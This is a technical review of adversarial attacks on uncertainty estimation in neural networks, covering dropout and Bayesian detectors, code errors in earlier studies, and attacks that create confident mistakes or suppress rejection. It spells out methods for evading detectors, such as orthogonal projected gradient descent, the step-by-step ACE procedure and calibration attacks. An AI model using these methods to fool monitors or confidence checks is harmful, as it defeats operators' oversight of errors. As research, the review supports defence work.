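When two models give class A probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the variances summed over the two classes and the mutual information are both 0.020. When the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the variances sum to 0.48 and the mutual information is 0.637. Feinman's score, which is the summed variance, is therefore a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty.

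The detector also estimated how densely training examples of the predicted class surround the image in the space of the last hidden layer. A logistic regression trained on attacked images combined the two scores. Over all attacks, the combined score had an AUROC of 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on house numbers. None of the attacks took the detector into account.

The behaviour of the uncertainty score on its own was less encouraging. Feinman and colleagues reported how often it was higher for an attacked image than for the original:

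| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 92.2% | 74.7% |
| Many steps, stopping at the first wrong label | 99.2% | 83.4% |
| Many steps, continuing well past it | 60.7% | 4.0% |

On CIFAR-10, uncertainty did not rise on 96% of the images when the attacker kept perturbing them after the label changed, even though the attack targeted only the label. This real network behaved like the linear example. The combined detector still reached an AUROC of 95% on those images, probably because their density score fell in nearly every case.

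### Carlini and Wagner's attack

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors, including both of Feinman's scores, against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. The attack, Carlini and Wagner's own, searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. When the attacker did not know about the detector, the dropout score caught 75% of the attacked images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. This attack tends to end close to the decision boundary, so high uncertainty is unsurprising. The density score did not work on CIFAR-10, where 80% of the attacked images had a higher density than their originals.

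Carlini and Wagner then attacked with full knowledge of the dropout detector. They first combined the classifier and the uncertainty score into a single function, but the detector still caught 60% of the images. They attributed this to a problem with the optimisation. The score depends on probabilities that range over several orders of magnitude, so the attack could not balance keeping the change to the image small with making the deception succeed.

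For the second attempt they dropped the uncertainty score altogether. They drew $K$ networks, each with a different fixed set of units switched off, and minimised

$$\sum_{j=1}^{K} \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_j(x')_i - Z_j(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

Here $Z_j(x')_i$ is network $j$'s logit for class $i$, and $t$ is the label the attacker wants. A network's term stops falling once its logit for $t$ exceeds every other logit by κ. If every sampled network predicts $t$, networks with other random dropout patterns will very probably predict it too, and the variance between them will be small.

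This attack succeeded 98% of the time. Carlini and Wagner designed it to beat the detector, but its loss function targets only the label. Fooling many versions of the network at once also produced low uncertainty.

The detector did force the attack to make larger changes to the images. On MNIST, the average length of the change grew from 2.05 to 3.68, large enough that people may begin to notice it. On CIFAR-10, it grew fivefold but remained invisible. Images made for one MNIST network also fooled a second one, trained on different data, 90% of the time, or 98% when the change was 15% larger. Carlini and Wagner considered the dropout detector the only one of the ten they had not completely broken, because evading it was about as hard as attacking a network one can't see.

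They also tried a statistical test that examines a batch of images rather than one at a time. It measures the difference between a set of natural images and a suspect set, then shuffles the two together many times to see how often chance produces a difference that large. The test found nothing unusual in 100 attacked MNIST images or in 10,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images, even though the attacker had not tried to evade it.

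### Photographs of cats and dogs

Smith and Gal moved from digits to photographs. They took a large network pre-trained on ImageNet, added dropout before a new last layer and trained it to distinguish cats from dogs. The detector had to separate attacked photographs from a mixture of unaltered and noisy ones. The attacks didn't target the uncertainty. The table gives the AUROC for an attack budget of 10 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255.

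| Attack | Total uncertainty | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 48% | 53% |
| Many steps | 7% | 71% |
| Many steps with momentum | 5% | 66% |

In the attacks with many steps, total uncertainty was nearly always lower for the attacked photographs than for the ordinary ones. Smith and Gal suspected that the network found many ordinary photographs ambiguous, which would give them high aleatoric uncertainty. Mutual information excludes aleatoric uncertainty, and it seemed to give a useful signal.

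Smith and Gal also explained that the signal is fragile because an attack that makes one label very probable reduces the total uncertainty, and once that probability is high enough, the epistemic part has to shrink too. They took their results as evidence that better uncertainty estimates would make networks harder to fool, though they did not present dropout as a convincing defence.

### Errors in the earlier experiments

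Feng and colleagues found three errors in the code behind this result. First, the noisy photographs had pixel values from 0 to 255, but the code cut them off at 1, so nearly every pixel became 0 or 1 and the pictures lost most of their content. The network had almost no epistemic uncertainty about these pictures, so the attacked photographs looked uncertain by comparison. Second, the network normalised each group of images with that group's own statistics, which may have made the groups easier to tell apart. Third, the attack applied the softmax function twice, which weakened it.

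Feng and colleagues corrected the code and measured accuracy on the accepted photographs as the system rejected more of the uncertain ones. Accuracy stayed flat or fell, so the detector did no better than chance, and epistemic uncertainty worked no better than total uncertainty. An improved attack also reduced the network's accuracy to 2%.

They found similar problems in papers that reported robust accuracy. Carbone and colleagues (2020) and Bortolussi and colleagues (2022) had tested Bayesian networks on MNIST and found that they kept nearly all their accuracy under attack:

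| Inference method and attack | Reported accuracy | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| HMC, FGSM | 96.0% | 11.6% |
| HMC, PGD | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational inference, FGSM | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Variational inference, PGD | 93.8% | 0.1% |

Both networks did slightly better against PGD than against FGSM, which was a warning sign because PGD is the stronger attack. Here too the code applied softmax twice. It also averaged the networks' separate gradients, many of which were zero because the logits were very large, and this left the attack with no direction to follow. Feng and colleagues don't dispute the theory in these papers, which concerns the limit of infinite data, but they see no sign of the predicted robustness in real networks.

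Another group proposed a training penalty to make Bayesian networks more robust. Their code computed the attack on a single randomly chosen network and used a step size many thousands of times larger than the attack budget. With both problems fixed and a budget of 0.3, accuracy under PGD fell from 3.6% to 0.04%.

### A test of four inference methods

Correcting old code shows only that particular claims were wrong, so Feng and colleagues ran their own experiments with HMC, MC dropout, ordinary variational inference and function-space variational inference. They used attack budgets of 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Because HMC takes a lot of computation, they ran it only on a small network of about 100,000 weights and left it out of the CIFAR-10 tests.

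The label-only attack was PGD with 40 steps, each based on ten sampled networks. It reduced the accuracy of every Bayesian network to below 7%. For HMC, accuracy fell to 0.6% on MNIST and 6.7% on FashionMNIST, compared with 1.1% and 8.0% for an ordinary network of the same design. Tests with smaller budgets showed no clear advantage for the Bayesian networks either.

Feng and colleagues also built a joint attack called PGD+. It uses 40 steps to change the label and another 40 to reduce the total uncertainty, staying within the same distance of the original image. The attacker doesn't need to know the correct label, because the attack uses the network's initial prediction instead. PGD+ worked better than either 80 steps aimed only at the label or an attack on a weighted sum of the two goals.

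The detector has to find the attacked images in a test set that is half clean and half attacked. Its score is the *average selective accuracy*. The system rejects the most uncertain 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 99% of the images, and its accuracy on the remaining images is averaged over these rejection rates.

Suppose there are 100 clean images, all labelled correctly, and 100 attacked ones, all labelled wrongly. If the system rejects attacked images first, it is right on 100 of the remaining 150 after 50 rejections, and on all of them after 100. If it rejects clean images first, it is right on 50 of 150 after 50 rejections, and on none after 100. Random rejection keeps the accuracy at 50%. Feng and colleagues give the best and worst possible scores as 87.5% and 12.5%, assuming that accuracy changes linearly over the first half of the rejections. Accuracy actually follows a curve, and the exact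 limits are about 84.4% and 15.6%.

| Dataset and method | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| MNIST, MC dropout | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| MNIST, variational | 75.0% | 35.3% | 20.3% |
| MNIST, function-space | 88.5% | 38.8% | 17.5% |
| FashionMNIST, HMC | 76.2% | 47.7% | 41.3% |
| FashionMNIST, MC dropout | 75.3% | 31.9% | 28.9% |
| FashionMNIST, variational | 62.0% | 30.7% | 24.9% |
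| FashionMNIST, function-space | 69.6% | 30.9% | 24.2% |
| CIFAR-10, MC dropout | 77.0% | 22.9% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-10, variational | 82.4% | 19.8% | 19.9% |
| CIFAR-10, function-space | 85.2% | 20.8% | 20.1% |

Under FGSM, every score is above 50%, which agrees with the 2017 experiments. The scores are this high partly because FGSM often failed. For example, the function-space network still labeled 42% of the attacked MNIST images correctly, which is how a score can exceed 84.4%.

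PGD targets only the label, yet it reversed the result for all the approximate methods. Their scores fell to between 20% and 39%, so these networks tended to reject clean images before attacked ones. A strong enough attack on the label caused most of the drop by itself. Adding the second stage usually lowered the scores further, but it made little difference on CIFAR-10 and slightly raised the MC dropout detector's score on MNIST.

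### The exception of HMC

HMC on MNIST got almost every attacked image wrong, but its uncertainty still helped to identify the attacked images, with a score of 63% under PGD and 60% under the joint attack. Feng and colleagues summarise the table by saying that all methods fail and come close to the worst possible score, which is not true of HMC on MNIST. They do acknowledge in their closing discussion that the approximate methods were less robust than HMC on these measures.

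The exception fits the argument that better inference gives better uncertainty, and it resembles Gal and Smith's result on artificial digits, where HMC's predictions stayed uncertain after an attack. But a score of 60% is only slightly better than chance, and on FashionMNIST, HMC's score fell to 48% under PGD and 41% under the joint attack.

The HMC network is also hard to compare with the others. Feng and colleagues say they trained it on 10,000 MNIST images to save memory, and a network trained on fewer examples should be more uncertain. They give its accuracy on clean images as about 96% in that description but 99.3% in their results, so it isn't clear which version they attacked. They drew 100 samples after discarding the first 100, with 20 very small steps for each. A run this short may not have explored much of the posterior, so the result may be weak evidence about exact inference.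 A fair test would train all four methods on the same images, run HMC longer and give the attacker more than ten samples per step.

### The same attack on unfamiliar images

Feng and colleagues also attacked the detection of unfamiliar images. They mixed familiar images with unfamiliar ones: MNIST digits with pictures of clothing, clothing with digits, and CIFAR-10 photographs with house numbers. They altered only the unfamiliar half. Those images have no correct label here, so the attack aimed directly at the uncertainty. The scores use the same scale as before.

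| Familiar images and method | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 83.9% | 61.0% | 47.2% |
| MNIST, MC dropout | 83.9% | 55.2% | 20.0% |
| MNIST, function-space | 84.1% | 60.0% | 15.5% |
| FashionMNIST, HMC | 77.6% | 61.9% | 45.1% |
| FashionMNIST, function-space | 76.8% | 28.9% | 15.2% |
| CIFAR-10, MC dropout | 77.5% | 75.3% | 15.3% |
| CIFAR-10, function-space | 80.5% | 78.2% | 15.2% |

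Without an attack, the MNIST networks separated digits from clothing almost perfectly. After PGD, function-space inference got the lowest possible score on all three datasets, so it rejected practically every familiar image before any of the altered ones. On CIFAR-10, one FGSM step made little difference, but 40 PGD steps made the detector fail completely, so a test with FGSM alone would have made these networks look safe. HMC again did better than the approximations but slightly worse than chance.

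### Confidence under attack in CLIP

Newer evidence comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with text. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with a sentence for each possible label, such as "This is a photo of a dog", and picking the closest one, so it can use labels it wasn't specifically trained on. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) attacked CLIP with a budget of only 1/255. They found that it was often less uncertain about the attacked CIFAR-10 images than about the originals, and they observed the same trend on several other datasets.

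The attacks were AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, and one based on Carlini and Wagner's loss. Both target the label and not the uncertainty, so the drop was again a side effect. The result also shows that the effect isn't limited to small networks trained on a single dataset.

Lu and colleagues measure the uncertainty by treating CLIP's outputs as evidence, in the manner of an evidential network. If $s_k$ is the cosine similarity between the image and the sentence for class $k$, the Dirichlet parameter for that class is

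$$\alpha_k = \exp\left(\frac{s_k + 1}{0.07}\right)$$

With $C$ classes, the epistemic uncertainty is $C/(C + \sum_k \alpha_k)$. By this formula, an attack on the label could create false confidence. Suppose the closest sentence has a similarity of 0.30 before the attack, and a wrong one reaches 0.35 afterwards. The largest parameter then doubles. If it makes up most of the sum, the epistemic uncertainty falls by about half, even though the attacker only wanted to make the wrong sentence the closest.

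To address this, Lu and colleagues retrain CLIP's image encoder on attacked examples. Earlier methods of this kind mostly pull an attacked image towards the sentence for its correct label, which can distort its similarity to related labels, such as "wolf" for a picture of a dog. They instead align the whole Dirichlet distribution, which covers both the relative preferences among labels and the total amount of evidence.

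They report that, on 16 single-label image datasets and one multi-label dataset, uncertainty is much better calibrated under attack, accuracy on clean images is preserved, and robustness is competitive with earlier methods. AutoAttack and the Carlini–Wagner attack are demanding tests of accuracy, but they aren't designed to maximize the evidence for a wrong label. An attacker who knows how the retrained model computes its uncertainty could add that goal to the loss.

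## How can an input be made to yield a wrong and confident answer?

An attacker can turn a correct answer into a wrong one and then raise the network's confidence in it, or start with an input the network already gets wrong and only raise the confidence. The second approach usually takes a smaller change, because the input doesn't have to cross the decision boundary.

### The joint objective

To get a wrong label and low uncertainty together, the attacker looks for the change η that solves

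$$\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; L(\theta, x+\eta, y) \;-\; \lambda\, U(x+\eta)$$

where $L$ is the loss on the correct label $y$, $U$ is the uncertainty score and λ is a weight that the attacker chooses. With λ at zero, this is an ordinary attack on the label, which can leave the uncertainty high. For example, it might push one network of a pair from "truck" to "frog" and the other from "truck" to "deer". The loss on "truck" would then be large, but the networks would disagree completely. The term λ$U$ penalises such outcomes.

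A large λ causes a different problem, because uncertainty has to rise as the input approaches the decision boundary before it can fall. The table shows this effect in the linear example with two models and 1,000 inputs. It gives the value of the objective, where $U$ is total uncertainty. A negative change moves the input away from the boundary.

| Change to each input | Probability of the wrong class | Objective with λ = 0.2 | Objective with λ = 2 |
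|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 2% | 0.00 | −0.18 |
| 0 | 13% | 0.06 | −0.63 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.55 | −0.69 |
| 0.2 | 87% | 1.97 | 1.28 |
| 0.3 | 98% | 3.88 | 3.71 |

With either weight, the best result in the table is the confident mistake at 0.3. But a gradient attack starts at 0, and with λ = 2 the objective increases from there as the input moves away from the boundary. The attack therefore moves that way and makes the correct answer more certain. In this example, that happens with any weight above about 0.6.

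Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, call this kind of failure *perturbation waste*. The attack uses its budget to meet one condition by a wide margin but still fails the other. They add that a weight suited to the end of the search may be wrong at the start, so there may be no fixed weight that works throughout.

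Their simplest remedy drops the weight. At each step, the attacker checks whether the network already gives the wanted label. If not, the step targets only the label, and otherwise it targets only the detector's score. PGD+ also separates the two goals, but in two fixed stages. The steps can still undo each other when the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions. Bryniarski and colleagues therefore remove from each step the part that would affect the other goal. If $a$ is the gradient for the current goal and $b$ the gradient for the other, the attacker uses

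$$a_\perp = a - \frac{a \cdot b}{\|b\|^2}\, b$$

With $a = (-0.8,\ 0.6)$ and $b = (1,\ 0)$, the step becomes $(0,\ 0.6)$. This is shorter than the original step but, to a first approximation, doesn't affect progress on the other goal.

The group used these attacks on four previously unbroken detectors. The attacks reduced the classifiers' accuracy to zero and the detectors' AUROC to below 50%. One of the detectors relies on decoy patterns planted in the classifier to lure attackers. Its designers had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time. With the same budget and the detector set to flag 5% of clean images, the new attack succeeded every time. These detectors were separate modules, not uncertainty estimates, but the same search can target an uncertainty score instead.

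### Gradients through an average

When the target is an ensemble, the attacker has to fool the average of $K$ networks. With two classes, let $p_k$ be the probability that network $k$ gives the correct class, $z_k$ its logit for that class relative to the other, and $\bar p$ the average probability. The gradient of the loss on the averaged prediction is

$$\nabla(-\ln \bar p) = -\frac{1}{K\bar p}\sum_{k} p_k(1-p_k)\,\nabla z_k$$

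If the attacker instead computes a loss for each network and averages the gradients, the result is

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} (1-p_k)\,\nabla z_k$$

Suppose one network still gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and another, already fooled, gives it 0.001. The first formula gives the logit of the network that still has to be fooled a weight of 0.09 and the other 0.001, so nearly all the attack's effort goes to the former. In the second formula, the weights are 0.1 and 0.999, so the effort goes mostly to the network that is already fooled. This helps to explain why Feng and colleagues recommend attacking the loss of the averaged prediction.

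With MC dropout and many Bayesian neural networks, the attacker can't know in advance which sampled networks will classify the image. The attacker usually draws a batch of networks, computes the gradient of their averaged prediction, uses it to adjust the image, and then repeats with a fresh batch. Larger batches give a less noisy gradient but take more computation.

### A constrained attack on a Gaussian process

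Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, avoided the weight by turning both goals into constraints. Their attack searches for the smallest change δ that satisfies

$$\text{confidence}(x+\delta) > 0.95, \qquad \text{uncertainty}(x+\delta) \le \text{uncertainty}(x)$$

where the confidence refers to the wrong class. The uncertainty of a Bayesian neural network changes too abruptly for this search, so they attacked a Gaussian process classifier, whose output is smoother. They fitted it to 750 examples from small two-class problems, such as telling a 3 from an 8 or spam from ordinary email.

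The attack always produced a wrong label, although the confidence often fell just short of the target, at about 0.948. Adding the uncertainty constraint hardly increased the size of the change to the input. The average change per feature was 0.029 without the constraint and 0.030 with it for 3s and 8s, and 0.053 either way for 1s and 9s. Similarly, in the Gaussian process with one training point, a short move from a familiar input barely changes the variance.

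Grosse and colleagues then gave the altered inputs to a Bayesian neural network that had not been used in the attack. It misclassified many of them with high confidence and low uncertainty. It misclassified fewer of the inputs made by attacking an ordinary network, and it tended to be more uncertain about those it got wrong. An attacker may therefore succeed more often by using a substitute model that has its own uncertainty estimate. In an earlier paper, *How Wrong Am I?* (2017), Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues had found that even untuned uncertainty thresholds rejected adversarial examples in many scenarios, but they later withdrew the paper.

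### Raising confidence in existing mistakes

In 2021, Galil and El-Yaniv, in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, introduced an attack that never changes a label. Their Attack on Confidence Estimation, or ACE, makes a network less confident when it is right and more confident when it is wrong. For each image, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the network's confidence in its predicted label and keep only the signs.
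2. If the prediction is correct, move every pixel value by ε in the direction that lowers the confidence. This brings the image closer to the decision boundary.
3. If the prediction is wrong, move every value by ε in the direction that raises the confidence. This takes the image farther from the boundary.
4. Check the label. If it is unchanged, return the altered image.
5. If the label has changed, halve ε and try again. After 15 failed attempts, return the original image.

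The attack does not change accuracy, so an operator who monitors only the error rate would not notice it. In the black-box version, the attacker computes the gradient on a stand-in ensemble and queries the target model only for its predicted labels.

Galil and El-Yaniv tested ACE on ImageNet and measured the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the error rate among accepted answers averaged over all thresholds. They multiplied the area by 1,000, so a network that is wrong 24% of the time and assigns confidence at random scores about 240. The table shows black-box results, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

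| Target | Random confidence | No attack | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 240 | 69.9 | 141.9 | 436.9 | 456.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 223 | 69.1 | 78.8 | 185.1 | 300.9 |
| Five ResNet50s, same kind of stand-in | 224 | 63.8 | 82.7 | 279.1 | 381.0 |
| Five ResNet50s, other stand-ins | 224 | 63.8 | 74.6 | 182.1 | 290.8 |
| VGG16 with MC dropout | 268 | 86.1 | 95.0 | 188.9 | 261.1 |

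The single ResNet50's accuracy stayed at 76.01% throughout. At the largest budget it scored 456.6, which is far worse than random confidence; the highest possible score at that accuracy is about 582. The stand-in was a set of ten other ResNet50s, which may explain why the attack affected this network more than EfficientNet-B0. The two rows for the five-member ensemble show how much a matching stand-in helps the attacker.

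For an attacker with access to EfficientNet-B0's weights, an ε of 0.005 was enough to fill the most confident 20% of the network's answers almost entirely with mistakes. The network makes mistakes on about 22% of the images, so the attack moved nearly every mistake to the top of the confidence ranking.

In white-box tests, larger ensembles resisted ACE better than small ones, and even the smallest did better than a single ResNet50. But an ε of 0.005 still increased the area under the risk-coverage curve about eightfold. With MC dropout, 30 passes gave no more protection than ten.

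SelectiveNet, a network that learns when to decline to answer, was also vulnerable. On CIFAR-10, the version built on VGG16 had an error rate of 0.67% among the answers it accepted. An attack with an ε of 0.005 on the part that decides whether to accept an answer raised this to 7.72%, and an attack with the same ε on the softmax score raised it slightly more, to 8.29%.

The results for the smallest budgets need some caution. A change of 0.0005 is an eighth of the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can store, so saving the picture in that format would erase it. An ε of 0.005 is slightly more than one step.

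ACE also needs the true label of every image to determine whether to raise or lower the model's confidence. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that another accurate model could supply the labels. Some attackers might not need labels because they don't care which predictions are correct. For example, someone who wants to ruin a lender could raise its model's confidence in every "approve" and lower it in every "reject".

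### Attacks without the true labels

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, attacked four models that answer questions about pictures, with a budget of 8/255. Their attack uses the model's own initial confidence instead of true labels. It treats high-confidence answers as probably correct and lowers their confidence, and it treats the others as probably wrong and raises theirs. Every character of the written answer has to stay the same.

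If a confidence score has an AUROC of 78% for separating right answers from wrong ones, exactly reversing its ranking gives 22%. The attack without labels partly reversed the ranking, lowering the AUROC on two confidence measures to between 26% and 46% for every combination of model and test set. An attacker who knew which answers were correct lowered the median AUROC to 9% or less across seven measures. The better a model's original confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones, the more an attacker can learn from them about which answers to target.

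An attacker who only wants a system to accept its mistakes can simply raise confidence in everything. In 2023, Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, studied attacks that lower the uncertainty whether or not the answer is correct. They compared three ways to do it:

- The *minimum variance attack* reduces the variance between the sampled networks' predictions.
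- The *auto-target attack* pushes all the networks towards the most likely wrong label.
- The *stabilising attack* pushes them towards whichever label is already the most likely.

With $S$ sampled networks, the stabilising attack minimises

$$-\ln\left(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p_{s,c}(x+\delta)\right)$$

where $c$ is the label that the average prediction already favours. This is the ordinary loss with the predicted label in place of the true one. The attack needs no weight λ, because raising the probability of one label eventually lowers both the disagreement and the total uncertainty.

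The classifier from the earlier example gets 100 of 1,000 pictures wrong and catches 80 of those errors by rejecting 200 pictures. If the attack lowers the uncertainty on every picture below the threshold, the error rate among accepted answers rises from 2.5% back to 10%. The operator could notice this attack because the system would stop rejecting pictures. An attacker who lowers the uncertainty on only some of the pictures would be harder to spot.

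Ledda and colleagues tested the attacks on CIFAR-10 networks with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, taking 150 steps and sampling 30 networks for each. The stabilising attack generally lowered uncertainty the most and did not reduce accuracy. The auto-target attack raised uncertainty before lowering it, as in the linear example. Uncertainty stayed high when the attacker kept the first image with a wrong label, but fell steadily when the attacker kept the image with the lowest uncertainty.

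Deep ensembles were the least robust method tested. At 8/255, the variance between five networks fell to about 0.000001, compared with about 0.0001 for networks trained with dropout. This seems to contradict the ACE results, where larger ensembles resisted better, but the two studies measured different things. Galil and El-Yaniv measured how well confidence ranks the answers, mostly after a single attack step, while Ledda and colleagues measured the absolute size of the variance after many steps. The attacker also sees all five networks exactly as they will be used, but can't know which units dropout will switch off. Ledda and colleagues expect larger ensembles to be more robust.

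The distance-aware network DUQ was easier to attack, because moving an image's features towards a wrong centroid serves both goals at once.

The same group also attacked a network that labels every pixel of a photograph. Such networks are normally uncertain along the edges of objects, and minimising the variance left much of this uncertainty in place. Pushing every pixel towards the most common label, usually "background", made the network more likely to miss the objects, which lowered both kinds of uncertainty across the whole picture.

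### Attacks that raise the uncertainty

An attacker can also make a system reject correct answers. Ledda and colleagues class this as an attack on availability, because it makes correct answers useless, but they did not test it. If radiologists can check 200 uncertain mammograms a day and an attack adds 300 more, the hospital must either make patients wait or accept more of the algorithm's uncertain answers, which lets more mistakes through.

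Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, tested this kind of attack on image classifiers, including one for traffic signs. To lower confidence in the predicted label $k$ without changing it, the attacker minimises

$$p_k(x+\delta) - \max_{j \ne k} p_j(x+\delta)$$

To lower the model's confidence without changing its predicted label, the attacker moves the image towards the nearest competing label and discards any step that crosses the decision boundary. To raise confidence, the attacker minimises $1 - p_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability the model assigns to its predicted label. Neither attack needs the true label. In the black-box setting, the attacker proposes a change, queries the model, and keeps the change only if the confidence moved in the intended direction and the predicted label stayed the same.

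Like ACE, the most damaging version of the attack by Obadinma and colleagues lowers confidence in correct answers and raises it in wrong ones, so it needs the true labels. They measured the damage with the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For a classifier with $K$ classes and accuracy $q$, they proved that this attack can raise the calibration error to at most $1 - q/K$. With ten classes and 90% accuracy, the limit is 0.91, which is reached when correct answers have a confidence of 10% and wrong ones 100%.

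Another version draws a random target confidence for each image. It does less damage, but the confidence values are less extreme and might look normal to an operator. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) extends attacks on confidence to graph neural networks, where the attacker alters the graph without changing the predicted labels.

### Attacks on the whole predictive distribution

*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* covers classification and regression with the same two objectives. In the simpler one, the attacker picks a quantity $g$, such as the predicted value, and moves its average $\mu(x')$ towards a target $G^*$:

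$$\min_{x'} \|\mu(x') - G^*\|^2, \qquad \mu(x') = \mathbb{E}\big[g(x', y)\big]$$

For a classifier, $\mu$ can be the list of class probabilities. A target with equal probabilities for every class raises the uncertainty, and a target with all the probability on one class lowers it.

The gradient contains the product of $\mu(x') - G^*$ and the gradient of $\mu$, and the attacker has to estimate both from random samples. Using the same samples for both would correlate their errors and bias the product, so the attack draws a separate set for each. It needs only samples from the model's predictive distribution and their gradients, so it works for posteriors that have no exact formula.

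The other objective specifies the entire distribution that the attacker wants, $\pi_A(y)$, and minimises its KL divergence from the model's prediction. For model parameters γ, the gradient is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_A}\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_\gamma\big[\nabla_{x'}\,\pi(y\mid x',\gamma)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_\gamma\big[\pi(y\mid x',\gamma)\big]}\right]$$

A ratio of two sample averages is biased, partly because the denominator is sometimes very small by chance. To correct this, the attack expresses the exact value as a rough estimate plus an endless series of corrections, each of which comes from doubling the number of samples. It draws a few of these corrections at random and divides each by its probability of being drawn, so that their sum equals, on average, the sum of the whole series.

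In regression, raising the uncertainty was sometimes hard. With two input variables and 1,000 training points, nearly all the uncertainty came from noise, which an attacker can't change by altering the input. With ten training points, most of the altered inputs moved away from the data, to where the variance was higher. One attack tried to quadruple the variance at a point among the training data, but a move of length 1 was not enough because the input had to go well beyond the data. When the two variables were almost perfectly correlated, the attack did raise the variance even with 1,000 points, but it also shifted the predicted value.

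A smaller change to the input was enough to change the prediction. On a dataset of Californian house prices, the attacker tried to move predictions to twice the average price. An input change of length 0.2 reduced the typical distance from that target from 2.27 to 0.36. In another test, the attacker was a winery that misreported a wine's chemical measurements to a rating model, a tiny Bayesian neural network. The model's probability that the wine's quality exceeded 7.5 rose from nearly zero to over 0.9. Part of that increase came from a wider distribution, because the winery aimed to increase the model's uncertainty as well as the rating.

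For classification, the paper used a small Bayesian network trained on handwritten digits. A change of length 0.5 was very effective at raising the uncertainty about digits, but lowering it for pictures of letters was harder. This is plausible because a familiar image only has to approach a decision boundary for the prediction to become uncertain, while a prediction is certain only if the sampled networks agree on one label.

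Attackers with limited knowledge had mixed results. In the wine test, attackers who did not know the network's architecture did almost as well as those who knew everything. In the regression with two variables, attackers who had different training data and a different prior never raised the variance, whatever the size of the change.

### Knowledge and size of the change

| Attack | True labels needed | Access to the target | Size of the changes tested |
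|---|---|---|---|
| Bryniarski and colleagues | No, only a wrong target label | Weights of classifier and detector | 0.01 and 8/255 per value |
| Grosse and colleagues | To choose the wrong class | Full model, or a substitute | About 0.03 to 0.05 per feature on digits |
| Galil and El-Yaniv | Yes | Weights, or predicted labels and a stand-in | 0.00005 to 0.05 per value |
| Ledda and colleagues, stabilising | No | Weights | 1/255 to 8/255 per value |
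| Obadinma and colleagues, raising or lowering confidence | No | Weights, or queries that return confidence | Not comparable across tests |
| *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* | No | Predictive samples and gradients | Total length of 0.5 on digits |

The sizes of these changes are measured in different ways. If a change of length 0.5 is spread evenly over the 784 pixels of a digit, each pixel moves by 0.018, or about 4.6/255. Carlini and Wagner's attack on the dropout detector, which had to change the label as well as keep the uncertainty low, needed an average length of 3.68 on digits. That is about seven times as long as 0.5, though the networks differ too much for an exact comparison.

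## How uncertain are networks about unfamiliar inputs, before and after an attack?

In tests without an attacker, networks often accept photographs of objects that belong to none of their classes. An attacker can lower the networks' uncertainty on many of the photographs they would otherwise have rejected.

### Near and far images

Hofman and colleagues tested 23 uncertainty methods on ResNet50, a standard image network, with three random seeds each. The familiar images came from ImageNet, and the near-OOD images came from SSB-hard and NINCO, a set of 5,879 photographs that people checked one by one to exclude objects from ImageNet's classes. The far-OOD images came from iNaturalist and Textures, a collection of close-ups of surfaces. They also ran similar tests with a smaller network on CIFAR-10, using CIFAR-100 as the near-OOD set. The table gives the AUROC for telling unfamiliar images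 from familiar ones.

| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credal relative likelihood | 80.6% | 82.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Credal wrapper | 80.0% | 82.8% | 91.8% | 95.2% |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 78.8% | 80.3% | 87.4% | 91.9% |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 78.3% | 82.0% | 90.1% | 92.8% |
| Single network | 77.7% | 77.9% | 87.2% | 91.2% |
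| MC dropout | 77.3% | 78.0% | 83.8% | 89.4% |
| SNGP | 75.2% | 76.7% | 84.7% | 88.4% |
| Evidential network | 73.5% | 74.3% | 86.1% | 89.0% |
| DDU | 68.1% | 79.8% | 89.9% | 93.5% |
| Posterior Network | 54.7% | 56.4% | 83.7% | 88.7% |

The ImageNet ensemble beat the single network by about four points on far-OOD images but by only 0.6 points on near-OOD images, less than the single network gained from temperature scaling. Temperature scaling can change the ranking of images because, with more than two classes, dividing the logits affects some images' probabilities more than others.

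The small gain may be partly due to how Hofman and colleagues built the ensemble. All ten ImageNet members started from the same pretrained weights, so only the randomness of further training made them differ. The CIFAR-10 members started from different random weights, and their ensemble gained 2.9 points on near-OOD images. When ten members shared everything except the last layer, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 was about 50%, no better than guessing.

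SNGP scored below the plain single network in every column, although Gillis and Trappenberg rate it among the strongest single-model methods. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) fits a Gaussian to each class's training features and treats low density as high uncertainty. It nearly matched the ensemble on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10 but did much worse than the single network on near-OOD images for ImageNet. With ImageNet's thousand classes, an unfamiliar object is probably more likely to fall near one of the Gaussians.

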